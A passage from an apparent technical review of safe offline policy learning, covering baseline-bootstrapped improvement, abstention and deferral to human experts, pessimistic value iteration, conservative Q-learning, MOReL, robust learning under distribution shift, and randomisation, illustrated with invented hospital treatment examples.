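The variant in the last column may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. It drops action 1 and reaches an estimated value of 3.2. It has no safety theorem, but it was safer and better than the original in most of the experiments. It lost this advantage when a random policy had collected the data, because the data no longer reflected the baseline's preference for good actions.

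For the original version, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss relative to the baseline is at most

(4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)) − estimated gain.

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor, and V_max is the largest possible total reward. Laroche and colleagues' main example is a grid of 25 squares with four moves, γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. With δ = 0.05 and a threshold of N = 20, the first term is about 128, although no policy in this grid can lose more than 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require raising N to about 33 million records per state-action pair. *More for Less* (2023) points out that the required threshold also grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. The theorem therefore cannot justify the thresholds of 10 or 20 that Laroche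 and colleagues used, and the support for those comes from experiments.

In the grid, the baseline had a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets of each size and examined both the average result and the worst 1%. Greedy learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, even from large data sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that one or two records determined their estimated values. SPIBB was safe except when the threshold was low and the data contained only ten episodes.

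Results on randomly generated problems with 50 states depended on the quality of the baseline. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the two versions of SPIBB avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. When it was barely better than random, greedy learning did better on average and was also safe, while SPIBB was too cautious on small data sets.

Counting works only if the same states recur. Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with a measure of how many nearby states the data contained for a simulated helicopter, whose position and speed are continuous. SPIBB still improved on the baseline, whereas the same deep learning method without the constraint did worse than the baseline. Two patients with 14 changing measurements will almost never match exactly, so a hospital would also have to decide which patients are similar enough to count together.

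SPIBB requires the baseline policy's action probabilities, which hospital records do not contain. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) addresses the case where the analyst has to estimate them. It also cites experiments in which Soft-SPIBB, a version with a looser constraint, safely found better policies than SPIBB. However, *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) shows that an assumption in Soft-SPIBB's safety proof does not hold in general.

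### Filling abstentions with the baseline

A count measures how much data there is on an action, but not whether choosing the action would make much difference. The two-stage learner described earlier abstains where near-optimal policies disagree. Sawarni and colleagues combine this learner with a final test in their Algorithm 3.

1. Divide the records into a training set and a test set.
2. Choose a series of abstention bonuses. The experiments used 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20.
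3. Starting with the smallest bonus, run the two-stage learner on the training set and let the baseline act wherever the learned policy abstains.
4. On the test set, estimate how much the combined policy gains over the baseline, and subtract z standard errors to get a one-sided lower bound.
5. Adopt the first policy whose lower bound is above zero. If none passes, keep the baseline.

For a single test at δ = 0.05, z is 1.645. Five such tests could together have an error rate of up to 25%. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of tests, so each of the five has an error rate of 1% and z rises to 2.326. The chance of wrongly adopting any of the five policies is then at most 5%, provided the estimates are close to normally distributed.

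An invented example with 2,000 test records shows how abstaining can help a policy pass.

| Bonus | Cases where the policy departs from the baseline | Estimated gain | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.020 | 0.0112 | −0.006 |
| 0.10 | 15% | 0.015 | 0.0056 | 0.002 |

The policy with no bonus would have passed a single test at the 5% level, but it fails the stricter one. Suppose the policies with bonuses of 0.01 and 0.05 also fail. The policy with a bonus of 0.10 departs from the baseline in a quarter as many cases. This halves the standard error and keeps most of the gain, so the policy passes.

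Sawarni and colleagues compared Algorithm 3 with two versions of high-confidence policy improvement and with plain empirical welfare maximisation followed by a single test. The artificial cases had five covariates, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a treatment effect of 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which ranges from −2 to 2. An ideal abstaining policy would decline about 2% of cases at a bonus of 0.01 and 36% at 0.20. The experiments varied the noise, the gap between the baseline and the best policy, and the number of records, from 200 to 5,000. All tests used δ = 0.05.

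Plain welfare maximisation did best with up to 500 records. With 1,000 or more, Algorithm 3 beat the baseline most often, and the policies it adopted had the largest average gain. Its error rate stayed at or below 5% across more than 2,000 repetitions. Algorithm 3 probably did worse in small samples because its test is stricter and the two-stage learner halves the training set again.

Sawarni and colleagues report 100 repetitions per setting in the main text and 500 in the appendix. The difference matters for rare events, because a measured error rate of 5% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points with 100 repetitions and 1.0 with 500.

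*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses a similar procedure for language models that write N answers to a question and return the one with the highest score. For each candidate N, it computes a lower bound on the improvement over a single answer, and these bounds hold for all candidates at once. It then adopts the N with the highest bound, or returns to a single answer if no bound is positive. Algorithm 3 would instead stop at the first success.

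### What the test protects against

Algorithm 3 is safe because of its test. The 5% limit would hold for any candidates, even random ones, as long as the test records were not used to choose them. The bonus affects only how good the candidates are and how easily they pass. The fast regret bound for abstaining policies does not carry over to the combined policy, because a real baseline may have a lower value than a coin flip plus p.

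In the invented hospital, for example, the doctors give vasopressin to only 20% of mild patients, and 82% of all mild patients survive, compared with 85% if a coin flip decided treatment. If the ideal abstaining policy for p = 0.08 leaves the mild patients to the doctors, the combined policy has a value of 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.71. The doctors' own value is 0.69, so the combined policy would pass with enough records, even though treating everyone has a value of 0.75.

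Starting with the smallest bonus makes this less likely, because the first policy tested is the one rewarded least for abstaining. Still, the test protects only against doing worse than the baseline on average. A policy could pass while harming one group of patients if it helped the others enough.

### Learning to defer from past decisions

Research on learning to defer replaces the fixed bonus with an estimate of how well the expert would handle each case. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, do this with records of past human decisions. They learn a routing rule d(x), the probability of sending case x to a human, by maximising the sum over all records of

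d(x) · (Y − C(x)) + (1 − d(x)) · (π(A | x) / P(A | x)) · Y,

where C(x) is the cost of the human's time. The first term uses the outcomes that followed the human's own decisions, so it needs no weighting. The second estimates the algorithm's value by inverse propensity weighting. In the invented hospital, deferring a mild patient counts for 0.82 minus the cost and treating one counts for 0.90, so the rule would not defer.

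Gao and colleagues tested the method on classification data converted into artificial decision records, with both simulated and real human responses. Together, the human and the algorithm earned more than either did alone, though the advantage tended to shrink with more powerful models. They also found reasons to train the algorithm and the routing rule together, which lets the algorithm specialise in the cases that humans find hard. An algorithm trained alone spreads its limited capacity over all cases, and the routing rule may then send everything to the human.

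The method assumes unconfoundedness, which can fail when doctors know more than x. Deferring to doctors is also most attractive in this situation. Suppose they give vasopressin to mild patients whose unrecorded culture results suggest they will respond. The 90% survival among treated mild patients then overstates what treating all mild patients would achieve, while the 82% survival under the doctors' own decisions remains accurate. The comparison is therefore biased towards the algorithm.

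Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, allow for this when they decide which patients to defer. They studied patients in hospital with acute heart failure who developed kidney injury. Diuretics relieve these patients' congestion but can reduce the blood supply to their organs, so doctors must judge how much to give. For each patient, the analyst calculates a range of plausible treatment effects that accounts for sampling error and an assumed amount of hidden confounding. If the range includes both benefit and harm, the system makes no recommendation. More records reduce the sampling error but not the confounding, so some patients may remain deferred however much data the hospital collects. Gutman and colleagues estimate from the records that their learned policies could improve on the outcomes of current practice.

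Unlike the abstention bonus, this criterion allows a recommendation for even a small benefit if the data firmly establish it. With more than two treatments, abstention can also be partial. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) proposes policies that rule out some treatments and let the clinician choose among the rest. The value of such a policy depends on how the clinician chooses, so the analyst must also model that choice.

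### Experts who err, differ and queue

So far the baseline has been a single decision-maker of fixed quality who is always available. Experts differ, and Gao and colleagues extend their method to choose among them when the records show who made each decision. For example, one doctor may be better with older patients who have several illnesses, and another with young adults. The method has to account for how cases were assigned to each person, which is simplest when assignment is random, as it often is for judges. It also assumes that the same people will make future decisions.

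Many deferral methods need every expert's answer to every training case, so five experts and 10,000 cases require 50,000 consultations. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) instead consults at most one expert per case, choosing the cases where the answer would best distinguish between the rules still being considered for routing cases to experts. It matched the accuracy of the standard approach with fewer than 40% of the consultations.

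An expert's reliability and availability may also change, for instance through fatigue or shift work. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for this setting that learns during use, using feedback only on whether the chosen answer was right. Its total regret over T cases grows at most as T to the power 2/3, so halving the bound on average regret per case takes about eight times as many cases. Under an additional condition the rate improves to √T, and halving the bound takes about four times as many. To keep learning about the alternatives, the method occasionally picks an answer or expert at random, which a hospital may not allow.

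Experts can be useful even when they are often wrong. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. A system that must use the forecast unchanged may stop paying for it, whereas one that learns to subtract the error benefits from it. On four test streams, the paper's method had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

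Limited expert capacity changes which cases are worth deferring. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies a language model that can refer questions to experts who have a queue. The best policy defers a question when the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the penalty for the review plus the delay it adds to the queue. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.1 for a review, and 0.02 per round for each waiting question, and the expert finishes a review in half of the rounds. For the last question of the day, deferral is worthwhile if the model's chance of error is above 12% when the queue is empty, or above 28% when four questions are already waiting.

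The algorithm from Saketos and colleagues must also learn how often the model is wrong, and it gets this feedback only on the questions it defers. If early results overstate the model's accuracy, the algorithm stops deferring and never gets the data to correct its estimate. It therefore uses a lower bound on the model's accuracy, which leads to more deferrals at first. In a test with 50,000 medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when the expert could review each question before the next arrived, but it was essential for low regret when reviews took longer. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, so their setup does not cover experts who make more mistakes as the queue grows.

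Queues and tired experts also limit what a test on old records can guarantee. The records show how doctors did when they handled every patient. Once a policy takes over some decisions, the doctors see a different mix of cases and have a different amount of time for each, so they may do better or worse on the cases left to them. Thomas and colleagues state the assumption that the process producing the data does not change, and they warn that the guarantees are only approximate when it does.

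## Pessimism, or choosing by the lowest plausible value

Many policies have nobody to defer to. A website has to show some advertisement, and a program that steers a machine has to send a command at every moment. Pessimism lets such a policy avoid options that the records barely cover without abstaining. The policy chooses the option with the highest lower confidence bound, a figure that the option's true value very probably exceeds.

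Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and treatment A has averaged 0.8 over 5 patients and treatment B 0.6 over 1,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution on that range, the average of n records differs from the true mean by more than √(log(2/δ) / (2n)) with probability at most δ. Setting δ to 0.025 for each treatment gives a range around each average, with 95% confidence that both ranges contain their true means.

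| Treatment | Records | Average | Allowance for error | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.047 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The greedy rule chooses treatment A, while the pessimistic rule chooses B. A would need to keep its average of 0.8 over about 36 patients for the pessimistic rule to choose it.

### A guarantee in three lines

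Let V_low(π) be the lower bound on the value of a policy π. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one with the highest lower bound. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, split the regret into three differences:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V_low(π*)]
 + [V_low(π*) − V_low(π̂)]
 + [V_low(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The second line is at most zero because π̂ has the highest lower bound. The third is at most zero because a valid lower bound on the value of π̂ cannot exceed that value. The regret is therefore at most V(π*) − V_low(π*), the amount by which the lower bound underestimates the value of the best policy. If each bound is an estimate minus an allowance, and no estimate is off by more than its allowance, the regret is at most twice the allowance for π*.

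How badly the data describe the other policies doesn't matter, as long as their lower bounds hold. All the bounds must hold at once, so each extra policy slightly widens every allowance. Going from two policies to a million doubles the allowance in Hoeffding's formula.

The greedy rule's regret can be as large as the allowance for the best option plus the allowance for the option it chose. If B is really the better treatment, pessimism's regret is at most 0.094, while the bound for the greedy rule is 0.71. If A is better, the bound for pessimism is 1.32, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pessimism protects against choosing a bad option that looks good by luck, but it may miss a good option that few people have tried.

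The proof also works with any other policy in place of π*, so the true value of π̂ is at least the highest lower bound among all the candidates. If the candidates include the doctors' current practice, and thousands of records establish how well it works, the learned policy cannot be much worse than that practice.

In Chen and colleagues' example of a poor action with a single record, the greedy rule chooses the poor action about 16% of the time, even with very many records of the good action. The pessimistic rule they analyse subtracts √(2 log(4A/δ) / Nₐ) from each action's average, where A is the number of actions and Nₐ the number of records of action a. At δ = 0.05, it subtracts 3.2 standard deviations from the average of an action with one record. It then chooses the poor action only if that record lies about 4.2 standard deviations above the action's mean, which happens roughly once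 in 70,000 tries.

### Pessimistic value iteration

In a sequence of decisions, an error about a late step affects the choice of every action that might lead there. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, trace the regret of a greedy learner to errors in valuing the states and actions on the best policy's path, which they call intrinsic uncertainty, and errors in valuing those on the learner's own path. For a policy fixed in advance, such errors can average out to zero. But the learner picks its policy using the same data that contain the errors, so it favours paths whose value it overestimates. Jin, Yang and Wang call this spurious correlation. It is a form of the optimiser's curse.

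Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, removes the spurious correlation by working backwards from the last step.

1. Set the value of every state after the last step to zero.
2. For each state and action at the current step, estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the next state.
3. Subtract a penalty Γ for the uncertainty of this estimate.
4. Raise negative results to zero, and cap the rest at the most that the remaining steps could earn.
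5. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the value of the state.
6. Move one step back and repeat from step 2.

The penalty must, with high probability, exceed the error of the estimate in step 2 for every state, action and time step at once.

In an invented example, a doctor chooses between medicine and an operation, and then chooses the follow-up care. The only reward is the final outcome, from 0 to 1. Medicine led to an ordinary ward in all 400 records, where the best follow-up care averaged 0.70. The operation led to intensive care in all 4 records, where the best follow-up care averaged 0.90. With a simplified penalty of 1/√N, the ward has a value of 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 and intensive care a value of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The same penalties apply again to the first choice, which gives medicine 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60 and the operation 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10,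 which step 4 raises to zero. The greedy rule would choose the operation. Pessimism chooses medicine, partly because so few patients had the operation and partly because so little is known about their follow-up care.

Jin, Yang and Wang prove that, if the penalties are large enough, the regret is at most

2 · Σₕ E_π* [Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)],

where sₕ and aₕ are the state and action at step h. The expectation follows the best policy through the real environment, so states that this policy never enters add nothing. If medicine is the right choice in the example, the bound is 2 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.20, no matter how poorly the records describe the operation.

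For problems where states rarely recur, Jin, Yang and Wang describe each state and action by a list of d features, φ, and assume that rewards and transitions are linear in them. The penalty becomes β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where β sets the scale and Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the records plus a small constant term. The penalty is small for combinations of features that are common in the data, even if the exact state is new. If each feature marks a single state-action pair, the penalty is again close to β/√N. They also prove that, for these linear problems, no method can improve on their worst-case guarantee by more than factors that depend on d and the horizon H.

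### Why covering one good policy is enough

Older guarantees for offline reinforcement learning typically required data that covered every policy under consideration. Suppose a hospital's doctors never use one of its drugs because it is dangerous. The data then doesn't cover a policy that always gives this drug, so the older guarantees fail for the whole problem. The pessimistic guarantee still holds, because the best policy would not use the drug either.

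Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, introduced the coverage ratio that Chen and colleagues use,

C* = max over (s, a) of d*(s, a) / d_log(s, a).

Here d* is the frequency of a state-action pair under the best policy, with later steps discounted, and d_log is its frequency in the data. With a single decision and one kind of case, about N/C* of the N records concern the best action, so its allowance is of order √(C*/N), and so is the regret. The learner doesn't need to know C* to benefit from good coverage.

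If the best policy uses an action that never occurs in the data, C* is infinite. Pessimism's guarantee still holds relative to the best policy the data cover, because the three-line proof works for any comparison policy. Without a coverage assumption, greedy and even optimistic rules can match pessimism's worst-case rate in simple problems, so its advantage depends on data that cover at least one good policy.

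At C* = 1, the records come from an expert who already follows the best policy, and imitation is enough. Rashidinejad and colleagues wanted a single rule that works well for expert data, for highly varied data and for anything in between. For one decision per patient and S kinds of patient, they show that pessimism has a regret of order

√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N,

and that no method can improve on this rate if there are at least two kinds. With expert data the square root vanishes, and the regret falls as S/N, since mistakes arise only for kinds of patient who never appear in the records.

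Pessimism is not always the best rule. Suppose there is only one kind of patient and the best action makes up 60% of 1,000 records. Choosing the most common action is then wrong with a probability of about one in ten billion, whereas the error bound for pessimism shrinks only as 1/√N. But an analyst seldom knows that the best action is also the most common. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, with one kind of case, the pessimistic rule cannot achieve the best rate for every C* unless the analyst knows the range in which C* lies.

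### How many records it takes

The sharpest result for problems with a limited number of states appears in the 2026 monograph by Chen and colleagues. Rewards per step lie between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. To come within ε of the best policy's value, pessimistic value iteration needs a number of recorded transitions of order

S · C* / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Chen and colleagues also construct a family of problems on which no method can succeed with substantially fewer. The formula covers every useful level of accuracy, whereas many earlier results held only once the data set had passed some very large size.

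The number of actions appears in this result only through C*. If the learner could query a simulator equally often about every state and action, it would need S · A samples rather than S · C*. Good logged data can be more efficient than uniform experimentation because most of the records concern good decisions. The required number of samples can even be smaller than the number of transition probabilities, S²A, so the learner may find a good policy without enough data to model the whole environment.

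Much of the progress since 2021 came from a better penalty. Rashidinejad and colleagues based theirs on the largest possible total reward, and their bound contained (1 − γ)⁵ instead of (1 − γ)³. At γ = 0.99, this increases the number of records in the bound by a factor of 10,000. The newer penalty uses the estimated variance of the next state's value, so it stays small where the outcome of an action is predictable. A variant that updates its estimates one record at a time does not have to store a model of the transitions, but when the number of steps is fixed at H, its basic form needs about H² times as much data.

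The bound can still require a lot of data. With 100 states, C* = 2 and γ = 0.99, and again leaving out constants and logarithms, it takes about 2 million transitions to come within 10 points of the best policy on a scale with a maximum of 100. The Californian records in OVISS contain at most 433,000 hourly steps, and their 14 changing measurements define far more than 100 states. Like the bounds for abstention, this one describes the hardest problems of a given size, so it cannot show whether a particular data set is large enough.

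Two papers refine the theory for single decisions. *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) replaces the ratio of frequencies with a more general measure of how well accuracy on the logged data carries over to a policy, and gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) studies learners that are penalized for departing from a reference policy. With the most common penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, pessimism requires the logged data to cover only the best policy. It needs on the order of 1/ε records to reach an error of ε, whereas earlier results under the same coverage condition needed 1/ε². Halving the error therefore takes twice as many records instead of four times as many.

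### Coverage when no two cases are alike

If every patient is unique, the ratio in C* is useless, because the exact states a policy encounters will not be in the data. Jiang and Xie describe weaker conditions that use features. If the error in a learned value is linear in the features, a policy's average error depends only on the average features of the states and actions it produces. The data then need to be informative only about that average, even if individual states are missing.

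Li and colleagues use the same structure to ask which pessimistic rule is best. They assume that the expected reward is linear in d features. The analyst keeps every reward function that fits the data well enough and values each policy by the function in this set that gives it the lowest value, instead of computing a penalty for each action. The set can be a ball or a box around the best-fitting function, after rescaling by how much information the data contain about each direction.

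The regret bound depends on v, the average features of the best policy after the matching rescaling, which gives more weight to directions with little data. For the ball, the bound is proportional to √d times the length of v, and for the box, to the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If d = 100 and v has only one nonzero entry, the box's bound is ten times smaller. If all entries are equal in size, the bounds are the same. Apart from logarithmic factors, the box is never worse, and Li and colleagues prove that it is close to optimal for a wider range of problems than the ball. With separate averages for each state and action, the box reduces to the ordinary lower confidence bound.

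### Conservative Q-learning and MOReL

Neural networks can estimate values for states that never recur, but they also produce values for actions that nobody took. If one of these values is too high, the learner chooses that action, and repeated updates pass the mistake back to earlier states. Two methods from 2020 became standard ways to prevent this.

Conservative Q-learning, by Kumar and colleagues, changes the training of the network that estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. For each record, it adds the following term to the usual prediction error:

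λ · [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_logged)].

Minimising the first part lowers the values of all actions, and the highest ones most. The second part raises the value of the action in the record. Suppose there are two actions with the same current value, and doctors chose action 1 in 95% of the records. The first part lowers both values at a rate of 0.5λ, while the second raises the value of action 1 at 0.95λ and that of action 2 at 0.05λ. The value of action 1 therefore rises at 0.45λ, and that of action 2 falls at the same rate.

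These rates are the same for 100 records as for a million. With a fixed λ, the method therefore penalises actions for being unusual in the data, even if there are enough records to measure their value precisely. Its advantage is that it needs no separate estimate of uncertainty.

MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, first learns a model of the environment. It trains several networks to predict the next state and treats a state-action pair as unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold. It then modifies the model so that every unknown pair leads to a halting state with a very low reward and no exit, and looks for the best policy in this modified model. The policy can combine known pairs freely, including in ways no doctor has tried, but it avoids paths with a high risk of reaching an unknown pair.

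In early comparisons that Rashidinejad and colleagues cite, model-based methods did better on randomly collected data, while methods that kept the policy close to the logging policy did better on nearly expert data. Implicit Q-learning (2021) avoids evaluating actions absent from the data. Chen and colleagues also describe work, continuing into 2025, that values a policy by its worst performance across all models statistically consistent with the records. This replaces MOReL's sharp division between known and unknown state-action pairs with a gradual one, because the plausible models differ more where the data are thinner.

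### A halting penalty and an abstention bonus

MOReL gives its halting state a low value, so the policy learns to avoid it. Halting may look like abstention, but an abstention bonus creates the opposite incentive by giving stopping a higher value than a coin flip between the two actions.

Halting also happens only inside the model. When a hospital uses the finished policy, the policy recommends an action for every patient, even one whose state is unknown, whereas a policy that could abstain would leave that patient to someone else.

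In the earlier example, a drug raises survival by one percentage point, according to a million records. The ideal abstaining policy with p = 0.05 declines such cases, whereas MOReL would classify both options as known and choose the drug. If nobody had ever given the drug to mild patients, MOReL would leave them untreated, because giving the drug would lead to the halting state. The two-stage abstaining learner's guarantee would not apply in that case, because the guarantee requires overlap.

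Raising the halting penalty keeps the policy closer to familiar states and actions, while raising the bonus sends more patients to the fallback. The halting penalty doesn't distinguish between actions when all the available ones are unknown, so it helps only if the policy can avoid such states in advance. Abstention helps if someone competent is available to take over.

### Pessimism without uniform overlap

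A pessimistic method can also compare whole policies without a model of outcomes, by penalising each policy's weighted estimate for its uncertainty. The invented hospital, where doctors gave vasopressin to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, provides an example. Each lower bound below is the estimate minus 2.13 standard errors, so all three bounds hold together with about 95% confidence if the estimates are close to normally distributed.

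| Policy | Estimated value | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.75 | 0.102 | 0.53 |
| Treat only the severe | 0.70 | 0.044 | 0.61 |
| Treat no one | 0.60 | 0.076 | 0.44 |

The greedy rule treats everyone, while pessimism treats only severe patients, as the doctors mostly did. If the estimates are exactly right, pessimism reduces survival by 5 percentage points. With the same proportions and about 1,200 patients instead of 200, pessimism would treat everyone too. If the doctors' current practice were a fourth candidate, pessimism would choose it, because its value of 0.69 can be estimated without weighting and its lower bound is about 0.62.

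Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, develop this idea for large policy classes. Their learner maximises the estimated value minus a penalty, which is roughly the complexity of the class times the estimated standard error of the policy's value. The standard proofs for such classes require overlap, which keeps the weights bounded. Their bound holds even when the weights are unbounded, because the penalty scales with the variation observed in the data. Capping the weights, an older remedy, avoids extreme values but can introduce considerable bias.

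The regret then depends only on the class and on the propensities of the best policy's actions. If these propensities stay above some positive constant, the regret falls as 1/√n, and no method can guarantee a faster rate in general. This is useful for data from systems that keep learning while they collect it. For example, a website that tests advertisements may soon almost stop showing the weak ones, so their propensities approach zero. The new guarantee holds however fast this happens, as long as the site keeps showing each kind of visitor the best advertisement for them often enough.

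The theory requires outcomes between 0 and 1 and exactly known propensities. Websites and randomised trials can record propensities, but hospitals generally can't. If the analyst has to estimate the propensities, overlap again matters for controlling the estimation error. The computation is also harder than in the greedy case, so Jin, Ren and colleagues use an approximate search over decision trees and choose the penalty's size by cross-validation. They found that pessimism improved the learned policies in simulations and on 33 real data sets.

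### A new mix of cases

Pessimism can also account for a change in the mix of cases. For the hospital where 80% of patients are severe, reweighting the old records gives an estimated value of 0.66 for treating everyone and 0.64 for treating only severe patients. Both lower bounds are about 0.52. The two policies differ only in how they treat mild patients, who now make up a fifth of cases instead of half, so the scarcity of treated mild patients in the records adds less uncertainty to the estimate for treating everyone.

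In 2025, *Offline Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift* extended the theory to problems where only the distribution of cases changes and the expected outcome can be almost any reasonably smooth function of the covariates. The paper describes the shift by a transfer exponent, which measures how sparse the old data are around cases common in the new population. It establishes how many records any method needs and proves that a pessimistic algorithm achieves the best possible rate.

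A sample of the new population's covariates makes the task easier. *Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift* combines such a sample with full records from the old population in a doubly robust estimator, so choosing a policy doesn't require outcomes from the new population. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, instead use a worst-case approach to estimate a given policy's value when both its choices and the mix of cases differ from the logged data.

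### When outcomes change too

The lower bounds so far account for having limited data from the setting where the records were collected. They do not protect against the same action later having different effects in the same kind of case. More data can make this problem worse, because the bounds tighten and the policy relies more heavily on relationships that no longer hold.

Distributionally robust offline reinforcement learning adds an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution of next states within a distance r of the estimated one. The pessimistic update for a state s and action a becomes

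Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · min E_P[V(s′)] − Γ(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the minimum is over all distributions P in the set. The usual version lets an adversary choose P separately for each state and action. The penalty Γ covers sampling error, and the minimum covers a real change.

Suppose 90% of patients recover after a treatment, with a value of 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. If an adversary may shift the outcome distribution by a total variation distance of r = 0.1, meaning that 10% of the probability can move from one outcome to the other, the worst-case recovery rate is 80%. With 10,000 records, Hoeffding's allowance for sampling error is about 0.015, so the treatment's value is 0.885 under ordinary pessimism and 0.785 under the robust version. With a million records, the values are close to 0.90 and 0.80, because the extra data nearly eliminates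 the allowance for sampling error but does not reduce the allowance for change.

The choice of distance also affects how much data the learner needs. Chen and colleagues analyse robust learning with a simulator of the original environment that can generate any number of samples for each state and action. At γ = 0.99 and r = 0.1, if r limits the total variation distance, finding a nearly optimal robust policy takes about a tenth as many samples as the ordinary problem, because the adversary's interference makes the values of different states more alike and leaves less to learn. If r instead limits the χ² divergence, which measures squared relative changes in probability, the learner needs at least about ten times as many samples as in the ordinary problem, and Chen and colleagues' best guarantee requires about 30 times as many. These comparisons ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

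Learning from logged data also requires coverage, and data that cover only the states and actions the best policy would reach in the old environment may not be enough. If a resistant infection sends more patients into organ failure, a policy that rarely reached that state before will reach it often. The learner then needs data on what works for these patients, but the hospital may have had few of them when the data were collected.

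## Randomising against an adversarial change in the data

A policy that always takes the same action for the same kind of case is fully exposed if that action becomes less effective. A hospital could reduce its exposure by tossing a coin and giving vasopressin to only half of its mildly ill patients. If the drug became less effective, the other half would be unaffected. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for one way of measuring change, a coin toss gives the best protection exactly where an abstention bonus would lead the ideal policy to abstain. The result holds only under several conditions, some of which are easy to overlook.

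### The order of moves

The worst case is easiest to define as a game. The hospital moves first and fixes the probability q of treatment for each kind of patient. An adversary who knows these probabilities then picks the most damaging distribution of outcomes within a distance r of the recorded one. The hospital tosses a coin for each patient only after the adversary has chosen.

The adversary need not be real, since the game is only a way of calculating how much the hospital could lose. The adversary chooses the change in outcomes before the coin is tossed, so the same change applies whichever way the coin lands. If it could wait for the toss and then worsen the outcomes of the treatment that came up, tossing a coin would offer no protection.

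### Wasserstein distance

Suppose the adversary can change patients' outcomes. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is the smallest average size of change per patient that turns one into the other. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, lowering the survival rate from 90% to 80% means changing the outcome of one patient in ten from 1 to 0, so the distance is 0.1.

The adversary can change both of a patient's potential outcomes, and Sawarni and colleagues add the two changes together. Lowering average survival by 0.10 with the drug and by 0.06 without it therefore requires a budget of 0.16. The ambiguity set contains every distribution of outcomes that the adversary can reach with a budget of r while the mix of patients stays the same. One of the paper's examples is a health service that has to decide who should get the latest version of a vaccine but has outcome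 data only for an older version.

### Why a coin halves the damage

Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average outcomes with and without the drug for one kind of patient. If the adversary lowers μ₁ by a and μ₀ by b, a policy that treats with probability q loses qa + (1 − q)b. Since a + b cannot exceed r, the adversary does most damage by spending the whole budget on the likelier treatment. The worst-case value is therefore

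qμ₁ + (1 − q)μ₀ − r · max(q, 1 − q).

A deterministic choice loses r, and a fair coin flip loses r/2. The formula is linear in q from 0 to 1/2 and again from 1/2 to 1, so one of the values 0, 1/2 and 1 is always best. For example, a hospital never needs to treat 70% of a group.

With m again standing for the average of μ₁ and μ₀, the better action has a worst-case value of m + |τ|/2 − r, and the coin has m − r/2. The coin is better when |τ| is below r. An abstention bonus of p = r/2 produces the same threshold, because abstaining beats both actions when |τ| is below 2p. The values match as well. If a policy uses only the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1, and we count each coin toss as an abstention, then

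worst-case value of π = V⁽ᵖ⁾(π) − r, with p = r/2.

This is Proposition 4.3 of Sawarni and colleagues. The same r is subtracted for every policy, so the policy with the highest abstention value also has the highest worst-case value.

The proposition also answers the objection that the abstaining regret gives the learned policy a bonus its competitor cannot receive. Any policy that never randomises has a worst-case value of V(π) − r. The abstaining regret is therefore the worst-case value of the best deterministic policy in the class minus that of the learned policy, provided a coin decides the abstained cases. The bonus is then the damage that the coin avoids, and the bound of order 1/n applies to this difference in worst-case values.

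If a hospital can use only deterministic policies, protecting against this kind of change doesn't affect which one it chooses. Each of them loses r, so the one with the highest ordinary value is still the best.

### The two groups of patients

In the invented hospital, vasopressin raises survival from 40% to 60% among severe patients and from 80% to 90% among mild ones. If r = 0.16, the worst-case survival rates are as follows.

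| Patients | Always treat | Never treat | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 44% | 24% | 42% |
| Mild | 74% | 64% | 77% |

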